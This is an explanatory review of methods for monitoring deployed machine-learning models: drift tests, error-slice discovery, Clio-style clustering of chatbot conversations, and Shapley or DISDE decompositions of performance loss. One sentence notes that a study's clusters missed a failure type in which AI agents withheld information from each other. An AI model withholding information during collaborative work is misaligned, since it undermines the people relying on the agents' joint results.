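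*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that works like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The method measures the error on each new labelled prediction, such as the gap between predicted and actual medical spending, and ranks it among errors from a reference set. The *p*-value is roughly the share of errors that are at least as large as the new one. If 39 of 999 reference errors are larger, *p* is about 0.04. When nothing has changed, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

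The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each *p*-value before it arrives. The bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε(*p* − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Setting ε = −1 is a bet on large errors. A *p*-value of 0.04 then multiplies the wealth by 1.46, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the game is fair and the wealth is what mathematicians call a martingale. If the model's errors grow, small *p*-values become more common and the wealth tends to rise. The full method spreads the wealth over the three possible bets and moves it between them in light of past results.

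The method raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen level *c*. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/*c*. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100. In a fair game, the average final wealth can't exceed 1. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, those wins alone would push the average above 1.

The method as described so far would also raise an alarm over a harmless change in the mix of inputs. Prinster and colleagues therefore apply importance weights to the reference errors, so that the new error is compared mainly with errors on similar inputs. A second gambler bets only on whether the inputs have changed, and the weighting begins when this gambler's wealth passes a set level. If only the first gambler raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for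 the weights to correct. The diagnosis is less clear when both kinds of change happen together, as they probably would after a real price cut.

In an experiment with medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 predictions. The shift was harmless, and the model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before. The unweighted method still raised an alarm, while the weighted method adjusted to the shift and did not. On small photographs that the researchers brightened, the weighted method raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes but did for the most severe.

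They also measured how many labelled predictions each method needed to detect concept drift. The rival method, from Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracked how often the true value fell outside the model's prediction interval. The strict setting allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the looser one allowed an average of one every 20,000 predictions.

| Dataset | WATCH, strict | Rival, strict | WATCH, looser | Rival, looser |
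|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but its advantage mostly disappeared under the looser one. The speed comes from the betting, since the unweighted version was about as fast. The weights help avoid needless alarms. WATCH also bets on unusually small errors, so it can raise an alarm when a model improves. Prinster and colleagues later found that their proof needed an extra condition, so WATCH's guarantee is slightly narrower than they first stated, but the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

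Both methods need a label for each prediction they use. The streaming service scores about 200 customers every 20 minutes, so a detection delay of 200 predictions would add only about 20 minutes to the 37-day wait for labels.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors, so they don't have to wait for correct answers. They track the share of inputs that the second model flags and raise an alarm when it rises by more than chance would explain. The method limits false alarms as long as mistaken flags don't become more common than in the reference data.

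They tested this with models that predicted whether people in a given US state earned more than $50,000, applying each model to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Feeding the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected only 1% of the shifts. But the second model also depends on the inputs alone, so the share of flags wouldn't change after a price cut that left the customers' data the same. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

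### Flagging single inputs

A drift test compares batches, so it can't identify one strange input among thousands of ordinary ones. Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how far it lies from the training data, for example by its distance from the most similar training examples, and flags those above a threshold. In their survey, Leest and colleagues trace the technique mainly to computer vision, where people worry that a model will be confident and wrong about unfamiliar images. A team could send flagged inputs to a person instead of acting on the model's output.

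However, a model does not necessarily fail on an unusual input. A 95-year-old subscriber who plays music all day may be unlike anyone in the training data, but the model can still correctly predict that she will renew. Suppose the streaming service flags the most unusual 1% of its customers, and the model is wrong about 20% of them, twice its usual rate. Its predictions are then correct for 800 of the 1,000 flagged customers and wrong for 200. Those 200 errors are only 2% of the week's 10,000, so 98% of the errors involve customers the service did not flag.

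A model can also fail repeatedly on inputs that resemble its training data. Amoukou and colleagues used a collection of celebrity photographs on which an image model did badly on men with blond hair, because it had learned a misleading association from the other training pictures. The training set included blond men, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar images could easily miss this failure.

### What engineers do with the alerts

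The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* often put alerts on every input and output column, and many of these alerts went off when the model was working well. One engineer estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had been worth waking up for. Another, whose company was building a model to predict which alerts people would ignore, said new colleagues panicked when first on call because they didn't know which alerts to act on. Teams that silenced alerts risked missing real drops in performance.

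Setting better thresholds proved difficult. An engineer told Shankar and Garcia that the hard part of monitoring was deciding when a metric should trigger an alert, rather than building the infrastructure, because "no one knows how to set those predicate values". Another engineer found drift measures useful mainly for explaining a performance drop to colleagues afterwards.

Later evidence also points to false alarms, though it is thin. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and only about 31 answered an open question about the difficulties of monitoring. The largest group of answers, 40%, concerned extra work and cost, including alert fatigue from false alarms. Only 8% concerned the quality and availability of data, including missing labels. This contrasts with the view of the engineer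 who called late feedback the number one problem.

Leest and colleagues rely on earlier studies for their claim that drift scores track lost performance only weakly, but experiments by Amoukou and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They removed most of the training examples from one part of a dataset, such as houses above the median age, then gradually reintroduced them after deployment. They ran 7,273 such shifts, with many repetitions, on four datasets. Although they had designed the shifts to expose a weakness, a test using the true labels confirmed a rise in average error in only 1,218 cases (17%). A test for an increase in large errors found harm in 2,971 (41%). Some of the other shifts may have done damage too small to detect, but a team that investigated every shift would have spent much of its time on changes with no measurable effect.

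Several engineers in the 2022 interviews worried little about gradual drift because they retrained their models often, in one case every day. But retraining can only keep up with changes as fast as labels arrive. Even if the streaming service retrained its model every night, its newest labelled examples would come from customers it had scored 37 days earlier.

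## How are groups of failing inputs found?

When the labels for a week's customers arrive, the streaming service knows which 10,000 predictions were wrong. Reading them one at a time would take too long, and counting them gives only the weekly accuracy. A slice is a group of inputs large enough to have its own error rate but small enough to suggest what its failures have in common. The slice of prepaid-card customers is easy to find if someone thinks to check payment methods, but a slice nobody has thought of is harder to find.

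### Collapsed lungs without chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs and other conditions in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model had apparently learned to rely on the drain.

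The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could measure the model's performance on each group. The team used the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors were already treating. The model did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

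The paper calls this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "collapsed lung" contains unlabelled subsets on which the model performs differently. The team found another example in a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, though there were just 38 of these. For that model, a radiologist had listed the types of fracture in advance. Such a list can't include a type that its author overlooks, and a reviewer looking through errors may not spot the pattern. Both approaches also take a lot of specialists' time, which is a reason to automate the search.

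### Combining recorded attributes

If the data come as a table, software can try combinations of columns. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present a tool called Slice Finder that does this. It first divides numeric features into ranges, so that each customer has a set of attributes such as "aged 20 to 29" and "pays by prepaid card". For every slice with one attribute, it compares the model's average loss, a penalty for bad predictions, inside and outside the slice:

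φ = √2 × (*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / √(σₛ² + σᵣ²)

Here *L*ₛ and *L*ᵣ are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and σₛ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of the individual losses. A φ of 1 means the averages differ by about one standard deviation. Slice Finder reports a slice if φ exceeds a threshold and the difference is statistically significant. It then adds a second attribute to the slices that did not qualify, tests the resulting slices, and continues until it has as many slices as the user asked for.

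Starting the search with single attributes keeps the descriptions short and delays the rapid growth in candidates that comes from combining attributes. With 20 features of 10 values each, there are 200 slices with one attribute, 19,000 with two and 1.14 million with three.

To test Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues flipped half the labels in randomly chosen groups within census data. The tool's search recovered these groups more accurately than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping groups, and much more accurately than simple clustering.

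However, Slice Finder never subdivides a slice that it has already reported, so it can miss a much worse group inside. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raise this objection and rank all sufficiently large slices by a score instead:

score = α(*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − α)(*n*/*n*ₛ − 1)

The slice has *n*ₛ of the *n* inputs and an average error of *e*ₛ, compared with *e* overall. The first term raises the score of slices with a high average error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The user chooses α to weight the two terms.

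SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination of attributes. Adding an attribute to a slice can only remove inputs, so neither its size nor its total error can grow. SliceLine uses this to calculate an upper limit on the score of any slice made by adding attributes to a given one, and it skips those slices if the limit is too low. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million single-attribute slices were large enough to consider. A cluster of computers then searched combinations of up to six attributes in about 42 minutes.

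The choice of α affects which groups SliceLine reports. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments. The prepaid-card customers are 2% of the total and have a 40% error rate, compared with 10% overall, so with that value they score 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.4. The app-store customers from the earlier example are 1% of the total and have a 50% error rate, so they score 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15. SliceLine discards negative scores, so it would not report the app-store customers despite their higher error rate.

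### Clustering similar inputs

A search over columns could not have found the patients without drains, because no column recorded who had a drain. *HiBug2* (2025) extends this kind of search to images by tagging them with attributes first, but it still depends on having the right tags. The alternative is to group inputs by similarity and check whether any group has a high error rate.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the chest X-rays with collapsed lungs. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images usually get similar lists. The team clustered the embeddings from the model they were testing. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them might well have noticed the difference. The method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays,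 where the clusters contained similar proportions of the subsets the team was looking for.

One reason for such failures is that training teaches a network to ignore details that don't help with its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these details may include the property that the failing images share.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore take embeddings from a separate model that has learned to match inputs with text. Their method has three steps:

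1. It computes an embedding for each input.
2. It groups inputs that have similar embeddings and also similar labels and predictions, so that a group might contain mostly missed cases of one kind.
3. It averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose own embedding best matches what is left.

"Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings" tests how often the Domino method finds slices, or groups of inputs, on which a model does badly. It uses 1,235 test cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a model was made to do badly on a known slice, for instance by making a type of image rare in training or mislabeling many of its examples, and the slice's identity was hidden from the method. Domino recovered 36% of these planted slices, while earlier methods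 recovered at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase Domino ranked highest as a description of the slice was its name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the slice was planted. The paper warns that such tools can create a false sense of security. Because Domino missed almost two-thirds of the planted slices, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no failing slices.

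More recent methods do better on standard tests. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts people understand, such as "blond hair", and bases its final answer on them. The method finds the concepts that contribute most to the model's errors and clusters the misclassified inputs by those concepts. The table gives the share of inputs in the matching group that belong to the known slice, both among the group's ten most typical members and in the whole group.

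| Dataset | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole group | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 72% | 17% | 78% | 70% |
| Celebrity faces | 63% | 45% | 92% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 70% | 51% | 82% | 76% |
| Pairs of digits | 44% | 20% | 95% | 90% |

Researchers usually report only the top-ten figure, which can make a method look better than it is. On the bird photographs, most of Domino's ten best examples came from the right slice, but 83% of the whole group did not. CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it groups only errors. Its list of concepts also included the ones that defined the known slices, such as the background of each bird photograph, and a team looking for an unknown problem would not have that help. CB-SLICE works only with models that predict concepts first, so a team with an ordinary model would have to train another one.

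### Slices that look bad by chance

Like a drift test on many features, a search that tests many slices will raise some false alarms. Suppose the model is equally accurate everywhere and the streaming service tests 1,000 slices at the 5% level. On average, the tests will wrongly flag 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 slices, even if the slices overlap.

Small slices produce the most alarming false finds. If the true error rate is 10% everywhere, the worst of 1,000 slices with 32 customers each will typically have about 10 errors, or 31%. With 1,000 customers per slice, the worst will typically have an error rate of only about 13%. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false finds unlikely with SliceLine because it usually requires large slices and people inspect the short list it returns. A minimum size does limit how bad a false find can look, but an average of 50 out of 1,000 slices will still pass a 5% test by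 chance.

The Bonferroni correction would test each of the 1,000 slices at the 0.005% level. A slice of 1,000 customers would then need an error rate of about 14%, instead of 12%, to be flagged, so the service would miss some real but moderate problems. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows false finds to make up to about 5% of all finds on average. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, takes the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *k* × 0.05/1,000, and flags the slices with the *k* smallest values.

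Both methods work best when the number of tests is known in advance, but someone exploring slices interactively doesn't know how many tests they will run. Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder tests large slices first, since these are more likely to be real problems. In a comparison on the census data, alpha-investing identified problem slices slightly more accurately than the other two methods.

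A team can also search for failing slices in one part of its data and test them on another. *SubROC* (2025) does this, comparing each slice with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. It then applies a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when slices overlap.

Fresh data also give a less biased estimate of a slice's error rate. A search picks slices partly because chance raised their error rates in the sample, so the measured rates tend to be too high, even if the problem is real. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) describes this selection bias and proposes corrections for it.

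### Grouping conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot's conversations have no columns for age or payment method, and most have no labels. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The system clusters the embeddings of these summaries, and a model gives each cluster a title and a short description. The system then groups related clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a general subject and move to narrower ones.

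In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

These clusters show what people talk about, not where the model fails. To find failures, an analyst can colour the clusters by another measure, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused a request. Grouping can also reveal misuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, and banned the accounts.

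Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. If all 250,000 conversations were from the US, the second figure would represent about five conversations, and sampling error alone could mean the true share was anywhere from roughly 0.001% to 0.005%.

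Privacy limits how far an analyst can follow up on such figures. Anthropic states that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, but the company ran the data collection and gave them aggregate results. An analyst might read that a cluster concerns failed attempts to fix a spreadsheet, but can't open a conversation to check the description or see what Claude did wrong.

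Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. With that minimum, a failure that affects fewer than 0.05% of the conversations in a run of 100,000 can't form its own cluster. This may become a bigger problem as models improve. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that the failures of newer GPT and Mistral models form fewer and tighter clusters, some in very narrow subjects such as a specialised topic in atomic physics.

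Researchers who have the full transcripts can check their clusters. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used a language model to describe what went wrong in 700 failed runs in which AI models had to work together, then clustered the descriptions into 16 themes. The researchers read transcripts typical of each theme, used the themes to design four automated checks, and compared the results with the judgments of three experts. Clustering can still miss some types of failure. When *LOGOS* (2025) compared machine-made clusters with an existing list of failure types, two types had no matching cluster: conversations that restarted unexpectedly and agents that withheld information.

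### From where to why

Several descriptions can fit nearly the same failures. In the census data, Slice Finder's top five slices included married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). There are almost as many husbands and wives combined as married people, so these three slices are essentially one group. The search can't show whether marriage itself or something that often goes with it, such as age, makes income harder to predict.

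Researchers can separate some of these explanations by comparing people who are alike in other respects. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* did this for a model that classifies mammograms. The model missed more abnormalities in mammograms with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms.

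A description in words can make a slice seem better understood than it is. Konforti and colleagues found a group of land birds that their model had mistaken for water birds, and many of the photographs showed water. But the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain the errors. The model's predictions about the birds' size also contributed. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people shown the same slice gave different explanations. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind.

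The prepaid-card customers could have a high error rate because most of them are new and the model has little listening history for them. Or perhaps their cards run out of money, so their subscriptions end even though they didn't decide to leave. If the first explanation is right, equally new customers who pay in other ways should have a similar error rate. If the second is right, more listening history won't help much, but a record of each card's balance might.

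## How is a fall in performance divided among changes in the data?

Suppose the streaming service has labels for two periods, and its model's error rate rose from 10% in the first to 20% in the second. Over the same time, a promotion raised the share of new customers from a quarter to a half, and a competitor's price cut changed who was likely to leave. The service wants to know how much of the 10-point rise came from each change.

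Economists have used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition since the 1970s to estimate how much of a wage gap between two groups comes from differences in characteristics such as education, and how much from differences in what people with the same characteristics are paid. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) connects this method to explaining why a model does worse on one population than on another.

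### Sharing out a rise in errors

In this example the price cut affects the two types of customer differently. The model's error rate falls from 6% to 4% among long-standing customers and rises from 22% to 36% among new ones. Combining each mix of customers with each set of error rates gives four overall figures:

| Mix of customers | Error rates before the price cut | Error rates after it |
|---|---|---|
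| 25% new | 10% | 12% |
| 50% new | 14% | 20% |

The service observes only the 10% and the 20%. It can estimate the 14% by importance weighting, which counts the new customers in the old data more heavily. It can estimate the 12% the same way, by weighting the recent data towards the old mix.

An analyst who changes the customer mix first sees errors rise from 10% to 14%, then to 20% with the price cut, and so attributes 4 points to the mix and 6 to the price cut. An analyst who starts with the price cut sees errors rise from 10% to 12%, then to 20%, and attributes 2 points to the price cut and 8 to the mix. Both account for the whole rise, but they disagree about the main cause because each assigns to the second change the 4 points that neither change would have produced alone. Those points arose because new customers became both more common and harder to predict.

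A change's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of the changes. The mix gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points and the price cut (6 + 2)/2 = 4, which splits the 4 joint points equally between them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied the rule to falls in model performance with any number of changes. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. If age affects listening and both affect cancellation, the data split into three mechanisms:

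*P*(age) × *P*(listening | age) × *P*(leaves | age, listening)

Dividing a fall in performance among changes in the data shows where the change began. Suppose that more young people subscribe and average listening rises, but people of each age listen as much as before. Only the mix of ages has changed, and that caused the rise in listening. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) uses a similar example.

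In Zhang and colleagues' method the mechanisms are the players. For any set *S* of mechanisms, *v*(*S*) is the rise in average error when those in *S* take their new form and the rest keep their old one. With *m* mechanisms in total, the share of mechanism *d* is

share(*d*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*d*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *d*, and |*S*| is the number of mechanisms in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the mechanisms in *S* change before *d*. The number of sets doubles with each added mechanism and passes a million at 20, so the method approximates the sum for larger graphs.

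The shares always add up to the total change. A mechanism gets a share of zero if it stayed the same or if its change never affects the model's errors. A negative share means that the change helped the model and partly hid the damage from other changes. The earlier paper *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used Shapley values to explain changes in the data rather than changes in performance, so its method could give a large share to a feature that the model doesn't use.

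### The same loss from two causal directions

Zhang and colleagues show with a small example why they need the causal graph. A model predicts *Y* as φ*X*, and its loss is the squared error. There are two ways the data could arise:

- *Y* causes *X*. *Y* has mean μ and variance 1, and *X* is *Y* plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
- *X* causes *Y*. *X* has mean μ and variance 1, and *Y* is *X* plus the same kind of noise.

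In both cases the mean of the cause then moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and nothing else changes. If *Y* is the cause, the model's error is (1 − φ)*Y* − φ × noise, and its average square is (1 − φ)²(μ² + 1) + φ². If *X* is the cause, the error is (1 − φ)*X* + noise, and its average square is (1 − φ)²(μ² + 1) + 1. The parts without μ cancel when one subtracts the old loss from the new one, so the loss changes by the same amount either way:

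(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

The whole change is attributed to the mechanism for *Y* in one case and to the mechanism for *X* in the other, so its size cannot determine which attribution is correct. Both causal directions are plausible at the streaming service. People may cancel because they rarely listen, or they may stop listening because they have already decided to cancel.

The two cases differ in other ways, such as *X* varying more than *Y* in one and less in the other. But Zhang and colleagues add that analysts generally can't recover causal directions from observed data alone. An analyst who assumes the wrong direction still gets an answer. Suppose φ = 0.5, *Y* causes *X*, and the mean of *Y* moves from 0 to 2, which raises the loss by 1. If the analyst assumes that *X* causes *Y*, the calculation attributes the entire rise to a change in how *Y* depends on *X*, even though *Y* only became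 larger on average and its effect on *X* stayed the same.

Sometimes the causal direction is clear from how people made the data. Zhang and colleagues examined models that detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. Pathologists had labelled the images by looking at them, so causation runs from image to label. The method attributed most of the accuracy lost between hospitals to changes in the images.

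### A split without a causal graph

The analyst who drew the wrong arrow in the causal graph is mistaken about causes but correct that the probability of *Y* given *X* changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method, DISDE, that aims only for this kind of statistical finding. It separates changes in *P*(*X*) from changes in *P*(*Y* | *X*) and needs no causal graph.

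An analyst can only compare the old and new relation between inputs and answers for inputs that occur in both periods. DISDE therefore constructs a shared population. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the old and new frequencies of input *x*, its frequency in the shared population is proportional to

*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

which is large only for inputs that are common in both periods. The method then moves from the old data to the new in three steps and records how much the average error changes at each:

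1. Keep the old error rates and move from the old mix to the shared one. The error rises if inputs that the model already found hard have become more common.
2. Keep the shared mix and replace the old error rates with the new ones. This measures the change in the relation between inputs and answers.
3. Keep the new error rates and move from the shared mix to the new one. The error rises if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

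For the streaming service, the shared population is about 64% long-standing customers and 36% new ones. The error rises from 10% to 11.7%, then to 15.4% and 20%, so the three terms are 1.7, 3.7 and 4.6 points. The two terms for changed inputs total 6.3 points, close to the Shapley share of 6. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between these two terms can be arbitrary. Here, most of the input effect falls in the term for rare inputs, even though new customers already made up a quarter of the old data.

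When there are many features, DISDE finds the shared population with the same kind of classifier that importance weighting uses. The classifier estimates the probability *s* that an input is recent. If the two samples are the same size, each old input gets weight *s* and each recent input gets weight 1 − *s*. These weights stay between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary importance weights, *s*/(1 − *s*), can become very large.

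Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They built a known problem into each training set, ran DISDE, and then tried a repair. The middle columns give the three terms in percentage points.

| Problem in the training data | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs | Repair | Accuracy on the new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
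| West Virginia data without education, used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Add people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

In each case, the largest term matched the type of problem the researchers had created. The standard errors were about 1 point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the main results.

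The Maryland case also shows that whether a difference counts as a "changed relation" depends on what the data include. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Because the model had no education column, people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. If education had been recorded, the same difference would count as a change in inputs.

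Changing a model's internal features can move a loss from one term to another in the same way. Cai and colleagues studied models that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One training method, DANN, pushes a neural network to produce features that look alike in both periods. It cut the loss due to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and answers rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total barely improved.

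### Which variables were involved

A team that learns only that "the inputs changed" still has to find out which inputs matter. Feng and colleagues therefore divide each part of a performance gap further, among individual variables. Their method doesn't require a causal graph of all the variables, but the user must separate baseline variables, such as age, from the rest. For each set of variables, they measure how well a shift in those variables alone would reproduce the pattern of gains and losses across different kinds of people. They then use Shapley values to divide the credit among the variables.

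They applied this method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages gave little guidance. The method picked out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The data could not show which diagnosis mattered more.

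In another test, a model trained in Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy to 66% in Louisiana. Most of the fall came from a change in how the inputs related to the answers, and income contributed most. Feng and colleagues suggest that differences in the cost of living may be a reason, but they did not test this.

All these calculations need labels from both periods. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) instead explains a change in the model's average prediction, which a team can observe sooner. The method uses decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. In a model of loan approvals, one question might be whether an applicant has a job, and the next, for those who do, might be whether they earn less than $50,000. The method attributes the change in the average prediction to changes in the proportion of people who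 answer yes to each question, among those who reach it. An analyst can alter one of these proportions without altering the others, which is not possible with the sizes of the final groups because they must add up to 100%.

For a model made of many trees, the method picks the tree that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a separate tree. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. For every type of model, less than 6% of the change remained unexplained on average. They also checked whether each factor's share matched the effect of changing that factor alone. The median correlation between the two was 0.998, compared with 0.875 and 0.755 for two methods adapted from earlier work, although they tested those methods by altering the data in different ways.

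These results show that the explanations account for the predictions, but not that the predictions got worse or why the proportions changed in the outside world. The method also can't detect pure concept drift, because it uses no labels.

### Averaging over orders or choosing one

Some methods choose a single order instead of averaging. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit-risk models, first tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains a fall in performance. It then tests for changes in their features, and attributes whatever remains, including any joint effect, to the model's own decline. At the streaming service, an analyst using this order would attribute 6 of the 10 points to the changed relation, instead of the 4 given by averaging.

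Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, argue for attributing changes in a fixed order wherever one cause influences another. These Amazon researchers explain changes in business figures such as revenue, not model errors, but the problem has the same form. Suppose a shop raises a price from $10 to $12 and its sales fall from 100 units to 85, so revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,020. A simple breakdown attributes a gain of 100 × $2 = $200 to the higher price and a loss of 15 × $12 = $180 to lower sales. But the higher price itself put buyers off. If past data suggest that the shop would normally sell 80 units at $12, then sales were better than expected, and the change in demand added (85 − 80) × $12 = $60. This method attributes the remaining change, a loss of $40, to the price.

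Shapley values would also account for the effect of price on sales. If the shop would now sell 105 units at the old price, they attribute $55 to demand and −$35 to the price. Zhou and colleagues object that the Shapley average includes a causally impossible order, in which demand changes before price. In their simulations, both approaches did well when only one cause changed, but their own came closer to the true contributions when both causes changed.

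However, they defined the true contributions using their preferred order, so the simulations could hardly have favoured Shapley values. The objection is also doubtful. An arrow from price to sales means that price affects how many units people buy, not that the shop changed its price before people's willingness to buy changed. If the streaming service knows that its promotion came before the competitor's price cut, it can reasonably report that errors rose by 4 points and then by another 6. That describes the sequence of events, but averaging is still a sensible way to treat the two causes equally.

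The fixed order has practical advantages. Zhou and colleagues' system covers more than 130 business figures and produces an explanation in 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the Shapley method they compared it with. It also needs causal knowledge only for the few links that its users add. Zhou and colleagues show results for one real seller, but the true causes in that case are unknown, so the evidence for the system's accuracy comes from simulations.

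### When the assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues assume a known causal graph with every variable measured. When the graph is right, their method usually identifies the mechanisms that changed. They tested it on artificial photographs of faces generated from a known graph. They altered one to six mechanisms at a time and compared these with the mechanisms that were assigned the largest shares of the fall in performance. The average match ranged from 72% to 100%.

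Wrong causal graphs are harder to deal with. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues assumed that three causes of revenue were independent when they influenced one another. Both the Shapley method and a simple breakdown attributed the change to the wrong causes, and a standard software check for faulty graphs did not reject the mistaken one. In another simulation, some of the graph's arrows pointed the wrong way. The check could not detect this error because it tests variables that the graph implies are unrelated, and this graph linked every pair. An unmeasured cause can also mislead these methods, as *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) acknowledges about its own estimates.

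The data from the two periods must also overlap, because reweighting can't add customers who are missing from the data. If the streaming service opens in a new country, its old data can't be used to estimate how well the model would have performed there before the price cut. DISDE handles this better because it puts the loss on new inputs in a separate term, but it also fails if the two periods have no inputs in common.

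Zhang and colleagues also assume that mechanisms change independently, but real events often violate this assumption. A competitor's price cut may make customers listen less and also make them more likely to leave at any level of listening. Its effect is then split between two mechanisms, and an analyst who knows this can add up their shares. But if the promotion also changed how much people listened, both events altered the same mechanism, and the method can't separate their effects. The method assigns shares to parts of the data, so someone still has to match those parts with events.

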